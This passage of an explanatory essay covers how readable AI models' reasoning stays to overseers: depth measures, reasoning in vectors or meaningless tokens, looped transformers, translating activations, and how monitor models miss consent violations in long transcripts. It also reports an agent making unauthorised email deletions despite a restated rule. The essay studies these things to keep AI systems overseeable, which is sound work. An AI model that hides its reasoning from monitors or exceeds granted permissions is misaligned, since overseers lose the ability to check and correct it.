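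Depth figures from different methods are not comparable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives a depth of 21,235 for an ordinary Gemma 4 model, using Brown-Cohen and colleagues' automatic calculator. That calculator had overestimated the depth of the Gemma 3 models by about 28% compared with calculations by hand, so the figure can't be compared directly with the maximum that Sheffield and colleagues found, even though it seems higher.

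#### What counts as readable

DiffusionGemma, the subject of that comparison, drafts a block of text all at once and then revises it over many rounds. Its depth is 1.1 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model if its intermediate states count as readable, and 28.6 times if they don't. The network is the same in both cases, so the figure depends almost entirely on a judgement about whether people can read the drafts.

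Sheffield and colleagues replace this judgement with a rule that a developer can apply before training begins. Tokens count as readable if the model learned them by imitating material that people understand, and if its developers haven't since added outputs without such a meaning or made the model treat the tokens as another kind of data. However, reasoning still counts as readable if ordinary training turns it into gibberish, so a low depth doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the text.

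A model can also get better at silent reasoning without getting much deeper. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Sheffield and colleagues think that Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's earlier models, but its measured horizon grew almost ninefold. Even if part of that growth is due to contamination, depth seems to limit a model's silent reasoning rather than predict it, and training determines how close the model gets to that limit. For example, developers can train a model to do in one pass what it used to write out in several steps, without making it deeper.

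### Reasoning in vectors

In a method called Coconut, the model ends each reasoning step by feeding its final vector back in as the next input instead of picking a word. This removes the bottleneck that Korbak and colleagues' argument depends on, because a result from the last layer can return to the first without becoming text.

The vector can also carry far more information than a token. A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 holds at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 8,192 16-bit numbers can hold 131,072. The network can't use all of that capacity precisely, but it no longer has to choose a single word.

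Training also works differently for vectors. The learning signal from later steps can pass back through a vector to the layers that produced it, but not through the choice of a token. Training therefore adjusts each vector directly to suit the next step, and nothing in this process favours vectors that resemble language.

Wordless reasoning can use tokens instead of vectors. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes models that reason in reserved tokens with no prior meaning. On tests of mathematics, following instructions and answering questions, they matched ordinary written reasoning with up to 11.6 times fewer tokens. An overseer could record all of these tokens and still learn very little from them.

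In a Fortune article about safety experts' concerns, Kahn (2026) describes reports that part of Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its results through the same block of layers several times before it writes a token. Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the method and taking it further. Companies have a strong reason to adopt such designs, because in some studies looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

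Running a model's layers in a loop a few times is a difference of degree, since 60 layers run twice are about as deep as 120 layers run once. But if the early loops at one token can read what the last loop produced at the previous token, unwritten results can return to the start at every token, and the chain of unwritten steps grows with the length of the text. Limiting the number of loops per token would then not limit the depth of the whole answer. OpenAI is confident that changes in architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over what it writes in its reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause of the wider decline in monitorability unclear, but they think greater depth is a plausible contributor.

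#### Translating activations into text

If a model reasons in vectors, overseers might still be able to translate them. Anthropic has trained Claude to turn its own activations into readable text, using what it calls natural language autoencoders. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input and then rebuild it, and here the compressed form is text.

Anthropic says such methods make unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect. OpenAI is also investigating monitors that read activations, but it is uncertain whether this and its other efforts will keep future models monitorable.

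A translation is weaker evidence than written reasoning because the model reads its written reasoning back and continues from it, but doesn't use the translation. A fluent translation may leave out the important part or invent something, and nobody can check it by reading the original vector. Researchers can instead change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes in the way the translation implies, as Anthropic did when it swapped soccer for rugby. This method is slow for a transcript of 100,000 tokens.

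Stronger training might not fix this. A translator that learns only to pack as much information as possible into the text could end up using ordinary words as a code. Sheffield and colleagues therefore don't count the output of a strongly optimised translator as readable. For now, translations are most useful for finding things to investigate further. For example, a translation of a model's activations might mention a test that doesn't appear in the model's written reasoning.

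### What an overseer can infer

A model that can keep track of only three letters in an n-back test may still be able to carry out a complicated plan without writing it out, so a low score isn't reassuring. A two-layer network can learn n-back almost perfectly, which means the task requires far fewer layers than a large model has. Models fail it mostly because they confuse similar recent items, misread the task or answer in the wrong format. These failures don't limit how many consecutive steps a model can take when the items are easy to tell apart.

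| Observation | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| low n-back score | the model has trouble with this test in this format | it can do little reasoning without writing |
| hard problem solved with no written steps | the model can solve that problem silently | it can silently do any task that takes people as long |
| success with written steps, repeated failure without | the model probably needs some of the text | the text contains all of its reasons |
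| harmless reasoning before a simple action | very little, since the action may have needed no written reasoning | the action had a harmless motive |

The experiments on interference are more useful to overseers because they point to preventable errors. If a travel-booking agent's budget has changed from $900 to $700 and then to $800, the user or the software can add the line "The current budget is $800; ignore all earlier budgets" before the agent books anything. The line is better without the old amounts, since Guo and colleagues found that a weaker model used an outdated value more often when it appeared near the question.

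The agent can then state which budget it is using and which message it comes from. If it says $900, it is using an old value, and a clearer record should help. If it says $800 but books a trip for $850, it had the right value and failed to apply it, so another reminder is less likely to help. The overseer should also check the booking, because the agent may not act on the budget it states.

Rules in long tasks need the same treatment, particularly after compaction. Ordinary software can store the current rules and values outside the conversation and insert them at fixed points, so that including them doesn't depend on a model. The agent may still break the rules. In the email experiment, restating the rule prevented only some of the unauthorised deletions.

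### When the overseer is also a language model

People can't read everything that agents write, so companies use other models to do it. OpenAI runs such monitors on all of Astra's work with tools. A monitor with the whole transcript in its context window could still rely on outdated information, as models do in interference tests when they give an old value even though the current one is in context. A long transcript may contain a permission, its withdrawal and a new permission for something slightly different, and the monitor has to determine which applied when the agent acted.

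In OpenAI's tests, a monitor had to judge whether Sol had obtained the user's consent before certain actions. In two cases it missed a violation because Sol's long reasoning confused it about whether approval came before the code ran and which action needed approval. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens. Monitors generally did better when the model had written more, since longer reasoning contains more evidence, but it also contains more details that a monitor can mix up.

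Earlier experiments suggest ways to make a monitor's task easier, although the researchers didn't test these on monitors. Models made errors in Wang and Sun's test when they had to report on many keys at once, so it makes sense to ask a monitor about one rule at a time. The models that Schnabel and colleagues tested were better at finding one hotel review than at judging the majority, so a monitor should be better at finding one unauthorised payment than at deciding whether an agent was careful overall. Software can also sort approvals and actions by timestamp, so the monitor doesn't have to work out their order from the text.

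The monitor should quote the passage each conclusion is based on, and a person or a separate program should check some of the quotations. Transect, a tool released by UK AISI, similarly lets human evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretations against the transcript.

Developers can also use models to measure whether reasoning is still fit to monitor. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) provides a prompt that any capable model can use to rate whether the text is legible and whether it covers the reasoning that matters. Because these ratings take little work to produce, developers can track both qualities from one model version to the next. But a model may be able to follow compressed reasoning that people can't, so people need to read a sample themselves if they want to remain able to check the monitor.

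Outside evaluators often see only a summary of the reasoning, written by another model. When UK AISI tested Astra on long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of these summaries were missing. Evaluators then have to rely mostly on the record of the agent's actions, and can't treat a missing summary as a sign that the agent acted without reasoning.
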